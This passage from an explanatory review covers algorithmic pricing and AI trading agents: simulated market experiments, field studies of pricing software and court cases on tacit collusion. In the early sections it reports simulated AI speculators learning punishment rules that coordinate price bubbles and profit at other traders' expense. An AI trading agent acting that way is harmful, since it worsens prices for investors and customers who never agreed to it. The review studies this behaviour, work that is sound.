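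Dou identifies two obstacles to such a scheme. One is that once the bubble is large, each speculator gains by selling before the planned round. In the example, if both plan to sell in round 3, neither gains by selling in round 2, which would earn 15,000 instead of 22,000. But if both plan to sell in round 5, a speculator that sells alone in round 4 earns 72,600 instead of 68,100, and its partner loses 20,000.

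The other obstacle is that punishment is a weak deterrent at the start. Speculators can dump their shares to punish a partner that doesn't help build the bubble, but this does little damage while the price is still close to value.

The agents overcame both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. These resemble the single triggers in the first paper but have to protect a sequence of trades. In the example, one trigger could fire if the price rose by less than 10 dollars in round 1, a sign that a partner had bought too little. Another could fire if the price later fell short of its planned path, a sign that a partner had sold early. If either trigger also ended cooperation in future episodes, a partner would have more to lose than the profit from a single bubble.

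Successful coordination usually meant steady high prices in the pricing experiments, but here it makes the price unstable, because the speculators make money only if the price first overshoots and then falls. The scheme also differs from accidents such as the 2010 Flash Crash because the traders who cause the swing profit from it.

### Language models as feedback traders

The feedback traders in this model follow a fixed rule and keep losing money to the speculators. Real investors might learn to stop, but some AI traders seem to have the same habit. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had language-model agents trade with each other in a simulated auction market. The agents expected recent price movements to continue and gave the latest ones the most weight. They also showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have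 lost it.

These habits shaped the whole market. When agents wanted to buy more shares than others wanted to sell, prices tended to rise afterwards, and trading was heavier when the agents disagreed more. Both patterns match the results of a classic experiment by Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams, published in 1988. The human traders in that experiment repeatedly produced bubbles and crashes, although they could work out the asset's value from its expected dividends.

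Other language models have behaved differently. Henning and colleagues (2025) found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people are, and Wang and colleagues (2025) report that newer reasoning models trade on the asset's underlying value. In a market of such models, speculators who plan ahead would find few feedback traders to exploit. Whether the scheme pays could therefore depend on which models investors use and what information they have.

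### Runs on an investment fund

Instability can also arise when nobody profits from it. *Ex Machina*, a May 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies investors who can withdraw from a fund early. Each withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, which the remaining investors bear. The setup has the same structure as global-games models of runs, so the experiment can test whether AI agents behave as those models assume.

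The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 choose between redeeming (taking their money out) and staying. Redeeming pays 1. If W investors redeem, staying pays

$$\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}\times 2\theta$$

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. The 1.25 reflects that the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and only 0.79 if all 29 others do.

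Whatever the others do, redeeming is best when θ is below 0.5 and staying is best when it is above about 0.76. In between, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria. Both kinds of AI agent made the right choice outside this range, but they behaved differently from each other within it.

Q-learners coordinated perfectly, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above. An investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin would use the same cutoff, so the Q-learners acted like level-1 reasoners. They hold no such belief, but the pattern may come from early training, when every agent chooses mostly at random.

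The language-model investors, all copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, didn't coordinate. Each received the payoff formula and worked out almost exactly how many others would have to redeem before staying was no longer worthwhile, but they disagreed about what the others would do. At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they expected everyone to settle on the better outcome. Others redeemed because they expected a run, treated both choices as equally likely, or prepared for the worst. Their instructions were identical and the randomness setting was zero, so tiny numerical differences between calls to the model were enough to produce different beliefs.

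Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund's investments now earned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of 2θ for certain. The average return was the same, so risk-neutral investors should not have changed their behavior. The language models hardly changed theirs, but Q-learners redeemed far more often, including at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did.

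The cause is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. At θ = 0.8, staying earns 1.60 on average if nobody redeems. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, five defaults in a row reduce an agent's estimate from 1.60 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. Five in a row occur about once in 3,900 rounds, and training lasted 500,000 rounds spread over 25 values of θ. Staying earns less as more agents redeem. If all 29 others redeem, it earns 1.05 on average, and a single default is enough to reduce the agent's estimate below 1. Agents rarely experiment late in training, so they seldom discover that staying would earn more on average.

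The same bias raised profits among Dou and colleagues' speculators. In both markets, Q-learners abandon an action whose results vary a lot. The speculators all gain because the action they avoid is an aggressive trade that hurts the others. But staying in the fund helps the other investors, so they all lose when they learn to leave.

The language models did better when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All of them reasoned that the others would redeem if θ was below some cutoff, as global-games theory predicts, and their redemptions closely matched the theory. Q-learners also matched it when the estimates were precise, but redeemed too often when the estimates were less accurate.

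Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers, said in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that choosing between language models and Q-learners involves a trade-off between stability and predictability. Language models stay closer to what theory recommends, while Q-learners move together but often in the wrong direction. The language models had an advantage in this comparison because their instructions contained the payoff formula, while the Q-learners had to learn everything from experience. Real investors rarely have an exact formula for a fund's losses in a run.

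### Attacks on a currency

The safe action for a Q-learner in the fund is to join the run, but in a speculative attack on a currency it is to do nothing, because traders who attack lose money if too few others join. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) trained Q-learners in a currency-attack game, with 1,000 separate training sessions for each version. In most versions, the agents received information about how much a successful attack would pay.

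When this information was private and inaccurate, the Q-learners attacked less often than theory predicts and missed profits. This fits the hot stove effect, though here the learners' caution protected the currency. When the information was accurate, they sometimes attacked too readily and lost money on average. Overall, better private information made attacks rarer, and Yang recommends it to regulators as a way to reduce the risk of crises.

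Q-learners could, however, be more dangerous traders than people. Human participants in similar experiments became very conservative when their information was poor, while Q-learners attacked more often than people did. Some Q-learners learned to attack together without any information about the payoff. Yang cites an experiment by Kim and Palfrey in which people who all knew the payoff coordinated on a crisis only 12% of the time.

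Public information made Q-learners attack less often when the payoff was very uncertain, but the cutoff they learned varied more between sessions, so crises became rarer and harder to predict. The agents could also learn to coordinate on news that had nothing to do with the economy. If two of them happened to attack after the same irrelevant signal and made money, both would raise their estimate of the payoff from attacking after that signal, and it would then predict attacks.

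Agents that trained longer, because they learned more slowly or kept experimenting, were also more likely to attack. Yang suggests that AI-driven crises have been rare so far partly because long training is expensive. If so, cheaper training would increase the risk.

### Whether this is collusion

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the language of Dou and colleagues' first paper, counting 322 uses of "collusion" and related words in 44 pages. Brown asks how there can be "secret agreements without agreements", since the paper's abstract says that the speculators have no agreement, communication or intent.

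The objection is partly about the word "collusion". Tacit collusion doesn't require an agreement, and the price-trigger result fits the term if the threat of aggressive trading keeps the speculators cautious. The high-noise result fits it poorly, because those speculators don't deter each other and each could earn more by trading more aggressively. Goldstein and colleagues' term for this case, "artificial stupidity", is more accurate.

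The competitive benchmark already allows for the fact that any large investor limits its orders to avoid moving the price. This answers a stronger objection, suggested by Brown's title, that careful trading is normal. In the first example, a speculator who buys 4,000 shares has already taken account of its own effect on the price. If it cuts the order to 3,000, it gives up some of its profit in that round and benefits its rival.

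Financial regulators may still care about the outcome. Dou told Fortune (2025) that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and similar bodies aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable. Investors face worse prices whether or not anyone agreed to cause them. That is a good reason to study the outcome, but it doesn't show that anyone did wrong. The difficulty is greater with the planned bubbles, because a person who knowingly pumped up a price and then sold might be breaking the law on market manipulation.

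### From simulations to real markets

Experiments with people raise the question of whether participants behave the same way in the laboratory as outside it. In a talk, Goldstein argues that this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents because "they do not know the difference between the two". The slides for the talk (Goldstein, 2026) more cautiously describe experiments with AI agents as "less subject to" the problem.

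The argument is partly right, because a Q-learner won't behave better when a researcher is watching, and the same algorithm would learn the same way in an identical market. But a real market has other participants, other software and conditions that change during training. Dou and colleagues describe their first study as a qualitative proof of concept.

The choice of algorithm alone can reverse a result. Planning agents created bubbles but basic Q-learners didn't, and default risk caused runs among Q-learners but not among language models. Researchers would need to know which systems traders use in a real market before they could predict what happens there, and Goldstein acknowledges that such data aren't available.

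Another problem is that language models respond to how an experiment describes the situation, as they did in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments. Anand and colleagues repeated their test with instructions that left out the financial context and got qualitatively the same results. This makes their finding less likely to depend on wording, but it doesn't show how the model would behave with real money, incomplete data and a manager's instructions.

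Other traders could also limit what AI speculators can do. Goldstein's early theoretical work suggests that people may keep an advantage in many cases because they have information that algorithms lack, although algorithms are better at processing market data. Human traders who recognised a planned bubble could sell into it early, leaving the speculators with fewer buyers when they tried to sell their own holdings.

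## What observation of deployed systems shows

In a simulation, the researcher knows which algorithm each seller uses and can force a seller to cut its price. Someone studying a real market usually sees only the prices and has to infer from them who uses pricing software and what it does. The advantage of studying a real market is that the firms chose the software themselves and real customers paid the prices.

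### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, but not how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software from abrupt shifts in their pricing, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. Most of these shifts came around 2017, when the software became widely available, which makes it more likely that they mark its adoption.

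Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a station might adopt it because a new competitor has just cut into its profits. To address this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption by the brand's headquarters. If a chain decides to introduce software everywhere, its station in one town becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to that town's market.

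Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, a 2020 version of the study by Assad and colleagues found no change in margins when one station adopted and an increase of 28% when both did. The effect on the pump price is much smaller in percentage terms. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre selling for 1.40 euros, a 28% increase in its margin would add about 2 cents to the price.

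Better forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because a station without competitors should also earn more if its software predicts demand more accurately. The pattern also fits poorly with the coercion model, in which one fast seller is enough to raise prices. Margins in these markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, possibly because it needed time to learn.

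The weakest point is the link between the breaks and the software. A manager who started changing prices more often by hand could produce the same break. Scattered mistakes of this kind would probably make the measured effect too small. It would be more serious if chains changed their pricing strategy when they introduced the software, because using the headquarters' decision doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude in an article on the results that adoption "may have softened competition".

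### A petrol retailer that lost sight of its rivals

In Australia, the major petrol retailers used a data platform called Informed Sources. Every 15 or 30 minutes, each retailer uploaded the prices at all its stations and received everyone else's. Motorists had no access to the data. After a competition case, one retailer agreed to leave the platform. Informed Sources then collected that retailer's prices by hand for the remaining subscribers, who could still follow them closely even though the retailer could no longer follow theirs.

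David Byrne and colleagues (2025) used this as a natural experiment, since a legal settlement determined when the retailer lost its data. Margins rose after the loss, even though less information might be expected to weaken coordination. A retailer that can't see its rivals' price cuts can't respond to them quickly, so the rivals can expect any price increase it makes to last, which gives it a form of commitment. In Brown and MacKay's example market, prices likewise end up slightly higher when only one of the two sellers can react quickly.

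However, the settlement also gave motorists access to the platform's prices, which could have affected competition separately from the change in one retailer's information. And because only one retailer left the platform, local events at the time are hard to rule out as a cause.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a talk by Byrne on petrol prices in Melbourne. Byrne found that shared price data had helped retailers coordinate without communicating directly, and that margins rose by about 30% over the period studied. Coordinating retailers occasionally raise prices in one large jump, then undercut each other daily until the next jump. Each retailer can see from frequent station-level data whether the others have joined the jump. People could do this without learning software, as long as the data arrived quickly.

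### Online retailers with different pricing speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected more than 3.5 million hourly price observations for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large online retailers. Two could change prices every hour, one did so once a day, and two did so once a week. The faster retailers' prices responded to price changes by the slower ones, which suggests that the faster retailers used automated rules.

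Websites sold identical products at very different prices. In an example from MacKay and Weinstein (2022), three websites charge $17, $14 and $13 for the same 15-pack of Allegra. All three prices could be above the competitive level, even though a shopper who finds the lowest one may feel that competition has worked.

Differences in how quickly sellers update their prices could raise prices even if nobody colludes. In Brown and MacKay's theory, the slower seller charges more than the faster one, and both charge more than the competitive price. In their data, the fastest retailers did charge the least. Using a model fitted to these prices, they estimate that pricing algorithms raised average prices by about 5%.

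No retailer changed its speed during the study, and a slow retailer might charge more because its customers care less about price or because its costs are higher. The 5% estimate therefore depends on how well the model captures demand and costs.

### Amazon sellers that undercut and reset

Many independent sellers on Amazon use repricing software, which adjusts their prices when competitors change theirs. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* tracks prices before and after sellers adopt it. An adopter's own price fell by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%, roughly as one would expect from software that automatically undercuts.

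But a seller can easily get a rival's undercutting software to raise its price. Suppose two sellers of the same product have undercut each other a cent at a time, from 20 dollars down to 12. One then raises its price back to 20. The other's software is set to stay a cent cheaper, so it moves to 19.99. The first seller goes to 19.98, and prices slowly fall again. Each seller has lost a few sales at most, and both now earn far more on each sale.

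Companies that make repricing tools sell a "resetting strategy" that regularly raises the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted the strategy. Musolff also used partly random variation in how the strategies ran to check that the resets themselves raised competitors' prices. This test comes closer than most field evidence to the forced price changes that researchers use in simulations.

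The resulting price cycles look like the Edgeworth cycles of Maskin and Tirole, but the data fit better with a model in which sellers choose pricing rules and let software apply them. In that model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. If more sellers learned to reset their prices with the same tools, prices could rise a good deal.

Musolff found that cycling was still rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller with a repricing tool. The software's immediate effect was to lower prices, and the sample was a convenience sample, so the 11.4% is weak evidence about prices on Amazon as a whole.

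### Rental software shared by competitors

Many competing American landlords get their prices from the same company. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, study two programs that recommend apartment rents, YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). Managers reportedly accept the recommendation 80% to 90% of the time. The study covers buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, including 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim used old industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used the software.

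Software could change rents in two ways. It might help each landlord respond faster to the market, or it might recommend the rents that maximize all its users' combined profit. Both would raise rents in a boom, but their effects would differ in a recession and in neighborhoods where many buildings use the same software.

| Situation | If software makes rents more responsive | If software coordinates rents | What Calder-Wang and Kim found |
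|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, users compared with non-users | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings |
| Recovery, users compared with non-users | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| More neighbors using the same program | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

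The recession result is good evidence of more responsive pricing, and the neighborhood result suggests coordination. Use of the other program nearby had no clear effect. But rising costs could also push rents up and occupancy down in some neighborhoods, so the comparison doesn't prove coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily renters move between buildings. From this they calculated the markup landlords would add if each acted alone, and the larger markup they would add if they maximised joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of a building's costs, one for each theory. If a theory is correct, unexplained changes in its cost estimates should be unrelated to factors that affect only markups. The test supported joint profit maximisation among users of the same program before 2018, but not between users of different programs.

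The markup from coordination came to about 25 dollars per apartment per month. Calder-Wang and Kim put the national total at 1.5 billion dollars a year, although 25 dollars a month for the 4.2 million apartments they count comes to only 1.26 billion. An earlier White House analysis, *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It put the markup at 70 dollars a month and the total at 3.8 billion dollars for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Those figures imply about 4.5 million apartments, so the two estimates differ almost entirely in the markup per apartment.

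Economists have suggested that the effect might be small because nearly full buildings have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive building nearby. These buildings compete weakly even without coordination, so their landlords have less to gain by coordinating.

Calder-Wang and Kim also used a merger to test for coordination. In December 2017 RealPage, which owned YieldStar, bought LRO, and its customers then included more than 95% of the landlords who used such software. If RealPage then coordinated rents across both programs, rents should have risen most where the two had previously split the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy. They think this is because RealPage kept the programs separate, but they acknowledge that the result would also fit a market with no coordination.

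The test can identify a markup that looks coordinated but not how it came about, and Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software. Annual data also don't show how quickly one building responds to another. Pooling landlords' data might change rents even if each landlord maximised only its own profit, a possibility that Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) examine in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. Either way, the mechanism differs from two programs learning to anticipate each other, because one company advises competing landlords. RealPage later faced lawsuits over its software.

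### Amazon's Project Nessie

The clearest known case of software that predicts competitors' reactions comes from a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer and competition agency, filed against Amazon in September 2023. Eighteen states and Puerto Rico are now also plaintiffs. *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises their allegations. According to the plaintiffs, Amazon noticed in the early 2010s that many online stores raised their prices after it did. It then built an algorithm, Project Nessie, to predict whether the store with the lowest price for a product would follow an increase. From 2014, Amazon raised prices where the algorithm predicted that the other store would follow, and kept them high once it had.

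An invented example shows how predicting a rival's reaction can increase profit. Suppose a retailer sells 1,000 units of each product a week at a profit of 2 dollars per unit, and considers raising each price by 1 dollar. If the cheapest rival follows, the retailer sells 950 units and earns 2,850 dollars. If not, it sells 400 and earns 1,200. Raising a price increases expected profit only if the rival follows with a probability above about 48%. If that probability is 80% for half of the products and 10% for the rest, raising every price would reduce average weekly profit per product from 2,000 to about 1,940 dollars. Raising prices only on the first half would increase average profit on those products to 2,520 dollars.

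According to the complaint, Amazon also had a separate algorithm that copied competitors' price changes to the penny. Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, described a "game theory approach" in which Amazon would never be the first to cut a price, and predicted that prices would go up. Together, these policies resemble a punishment strategy, because a competitor gains little from cutting its price if Amazon immediately matches the cut. With Nessie, Amazon instead moved first, because it could predict that competitors would match its prices.

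The plaintiffs say that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, turning it off when media attention and customer traffic were high. They allege that Nessie brought in more than a billion dollars. Amazon paused it in 2019, which they attribute to regulatory scrutiny. In January 2022 Doug Herrington, a senior Amazon executive, asked about turning "our old friend" Nessie back on.

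Amazon told reporters in 2023 that the FTC had mischaracterised Nessie. It said the tool was meant to stop price matching from driving some prices unsustainably low, ran for a few years on a subset of products, didn't work as intended and was scrapped. In court, Amazon argued more generally that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and identified no harm to consumers, as Shepardson reported. It also argued that the claim about Nessie came too late and had no basis in precedent.

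In September 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's claim about Nessie to proceed. The claim relies on no antitrust law except the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition. *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*, a note by the law firm BCLP, calls it the first such claim a federal court has upheld in more than 40 years. At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

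Chun dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's consumer-protection claims in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025) describes Nessie as "a predictive pricing tool rather than an agreement". Chun also reasoned that a shopper could buy from another store at the same or a lower price. But that option helps shoppers little if Nessie chose products whose prices the other store was about to raise too.

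The trial is due to begin on March 29, 2027, and Chun will decide the case without a jury. Both sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, and their replies are due on December 23, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. The trial date could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides disagreed over whether to keep the March date after a California judge called the January start of another Amazon trial unrealistic. The FTC's larger claim, that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, concerns how Amazon treats sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, not Nessie.

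The FTC has accused Amazon executives of using auto-deleting messages to hide evidence about the pricing rules, which Amazon denies. In July 2026 Chun ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as privileged, according to Law360's case log, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*.

### The 23-million-dollar book

Predictable reactions can also push prices far beyond what any seller wants. The Amazon booksellers in Eisen's story brought their prices back to normal after the peak, but the same two rules could have started the climb again. The first seller's price fell to 106.23 dollars, and the second's followed to 134.97, still 1.270589 times as much. If nobody had stepped in after that, the prices would have developed as follows:

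| Day | First seller: 0.9983 × the second's last price | Second seller: 1.270589 × the first's new price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $106.23 | $134.97 |
| 1 | $134.74 | $171.20 |
| 2 | $170.91 | $217.16 |
| 3 | $216.79 | $275.45 |
| 10 | $1,145 | $1,455 |
| 30 | $133,000 | $169,000 |
| 50 | $15.5 million | $19.7 million |

On day 51, the second seller's price would have passed the old record of $23.7 million. Each rule makes some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it needed a higher price to cover the cost. If both had used the first seller's rule, the price would have fallen by about 0.3% a day.

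Eisen inferred the rules from the prices without seeing either program. The inference is convincing because the rules were so simple and the same two ratios recurred day after day. The case shows that such a spiral can happen, but not how often. The spiral did little damage, since a buyer could ignore the offers.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 affected far more people. The main American share indexes were already down by more than 4% that day amid worries about European government debt. They then fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual securities made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values.

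Investigators could see which account had placed each order, information that studies of retail prices usually lack. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces that day's crash to a mutual fund company that was selling futures to protect itself against falling share prices. The company was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

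High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. Much of their trading was with each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program treated this volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If volume rose from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the program would raise its own sales from 4,500 to 9,000, even if nobody wanted to hold the extra contracts. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic five-second trading halt.

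CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on this seller, whose orders made up less than 9% of volume while the program ran. The regulators' figures show that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the halt began, so it sold more than half of its total while prices were recovering. The data company Nanex said the program mostly waited for buyers to accept its price instead of accepting lower and lower bids.

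Other researchers looked for different causes of the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019) found that the trading that normally keeps futures prices in line with share prices broke down shortly beforehand. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders behaved much as usual while prices fell. If so, the crash required only that they keep following their usual rules after other buyers had left.

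In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, who had used a program to place large sell orders he did not intend to fill on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. This practice, a form of spoofing, makes other traders expect the price to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. He had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) concluded that the spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that a large sale of stock-index futures in a market already under strain was a better explanation.

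The fund's program and the booksellers' software followed fixed rules and did not learn. Feedback between predictable reactions was enough to cause runaway price changes. These cases don't show whether learning software would make such episodes rarer or more common. A program with experience of crashes might learn to slow its sales when buyers disappear, or to sell before everyone else.

### What field data cannot show

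None of the price studies identifies the algorithm that set the prices. The German margins might come from software that learned to avoid undercutting, from a fixed rule that matched rivals' prices, or from settings that managers changed after a year of poor results. Each explanation would call for a different response, but all three could produce the same price and margin data.

Even when the algorithm is known, the cause of its high prices may not be. In the simulations, similar prices came from threats of retaliation, failures to explore and shared errors. Researchers tried to tell these causes apart by switching off learning and forcing a price change, but they still disagreed about the results. Someone observing a live market can't switch off learning. To see the effect of a forced price change, they would have to become a seller or find an accident that had the same effect.

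Researchers can instead use field data to make the shoppers in a simulation more realistic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, trained learning sellers in a simulated market based on Amazon data. The sellers chose both their prices and their advertising bids. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, when shoppers compared products less, the sellers competed less for advertising, and their lower costs led to prices below the competitive level. When shoppers compared products more, prices rose above that level. However, the researchers still chose the sellers' algorithm, which may differ from what Amazon's sellers use.

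Internal documents can fill some of these gaps, but they usually become public only through lawsuits, as with Nessie. A newer case could reveal how petrol retailers set prices. In June 2026, consumers proposed a class action accusing Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven and other fuel sellers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to a company called Kalibrate (Koenig 2026, *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*). The claim is unproven. Pump prices alone would not easily show whether the stations had followed shared recommendations or learned to follow each other.

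## How competition law treats coordination without agreement

The outcome of the proposed class action over petrol prices will depend on how the stations set their prices. Following a shared adviser can be illegal price-fixing, but the same prices would probably be lawful if each station's own software had learned to follow the others.

### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main American law against price-fixing, applies only if firms have agreed on something. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit listed phrases that courts use to describe such an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal whether or not it does any harm. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition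 against the benefits.

Few cartels leave direct evidence of an agreement, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Similar prices aren't enough, because sellers who watch each other may reach them independently. A plaintiff must also show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behavior that would make no sense for a firm competing alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

The Third Circuit acknowledges that motive and odd behavior are weak evidence of an agreement in a market with few sellers. In the standard pricing game, a patient seller that expects retaliation has a motive to keep prices high and passes up profitable chances to undercut its rivals, even though it has not agreed to anything.

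Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. The EU's Court of Justice set the limits in *Suiker Unie*, a 1975 case about sugar producers. Firms may "adapt themselves intelligently to the existing and anticipated conduct of their competitors", but they may not have any contact, even indirect, that aims to influence a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans. A program that predicts a rival's reaction from public prices stays within these limits.

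American lawyers argued about this rule long before pricing software existed. Donald Turner defended it in 1962, arguing that a court could hardly order a seller to ignore how its rivals would react. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that tacit collusion is an agreement in substance, since a seller that raises its price makes an offer and its rivals accept by following. Turner's view prevailed, and in 2015 Posner, by then a judge, held in a case about text-message prices that tacit collusion does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

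Sellers that share a pricing service have at least signed contracts with it, which a court can examine. When separate programs learn to coordinate from public prices, there is no such contract, and the sellers have had no contact with each other. A firm that exploits a predictable rival acts alone, and the rival may never notice.

### Two cases about the same hotel software

The two leading American decisions on shared software both involve Cendyn, whose software recommends hotel room prices. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had adopted the software at different times over about a decade. Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations.

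The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the software company is the hub, the hotels are the spokes and the agreement among the hotels is the rim. The guests dropped that claim on appeal and argued only that the separate licences had together raised prices.

On August 15, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, upheld the dismissal of the case. The licences required the hotels to pay for software but did not limit their room prices. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but each still wants to win the others' customers.

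The comparison with research on guests is weaker for price recommendations. A hotel that knows its rivals nearly always follow the same program can better predict whether they will match a price increase, while research on guests doesn't tell it what rivals will charge. But according to the court, even knowing that rivals follow the same program would not make the hotels' choices illegal, because firms may observe each other and act alike.

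The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* warns that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, but the opinion is narrower than that. The guests had not claimed that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court noted that its analysis might change if they had. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

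In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels made the claim that was missing in the Las Vegas case. They alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, that the software combined them with competitors' data, and that every hotel knew this. Hotels could override a recommended price, but Cendyn allegedly told them to do so only in extreme circumstances and scored them on how often they overrode it. A Cendyn executive had also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

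The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the guests had not explained how the software exchanged information. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reversed the dismissal. It held that the guests could not be expected to describe proprietary software before they could obtain evidence about it.

The court also relied on the hotels' prices. The hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casino-hotels have a special reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. In 2019 casinos brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue and rooms only 19%. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for keeping room prices high as occupancy fell.

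The higher room rates could have other explanations. American consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, so the real increase was closer to 9%. Each hotel may also have kept its rates high because it expected the others to match any cut, which would be lawful. The alleged pooling of data is therefore stronger evidence of an agreement than the price pattern.

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit's decision as a break from the Ninth Circuit. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, more cautiously call it a potential conflict. The two rulings are compatible because the courts considered different claims about the same company. According to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels*, complaints increasingly survive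 if they allege that each competitor knew its confidential data affected the others' recommended prices.

*Cornish-Adebiyi* decides only that the case can continue. The guests must still prove that the software works as they say.

### The case against RealPage

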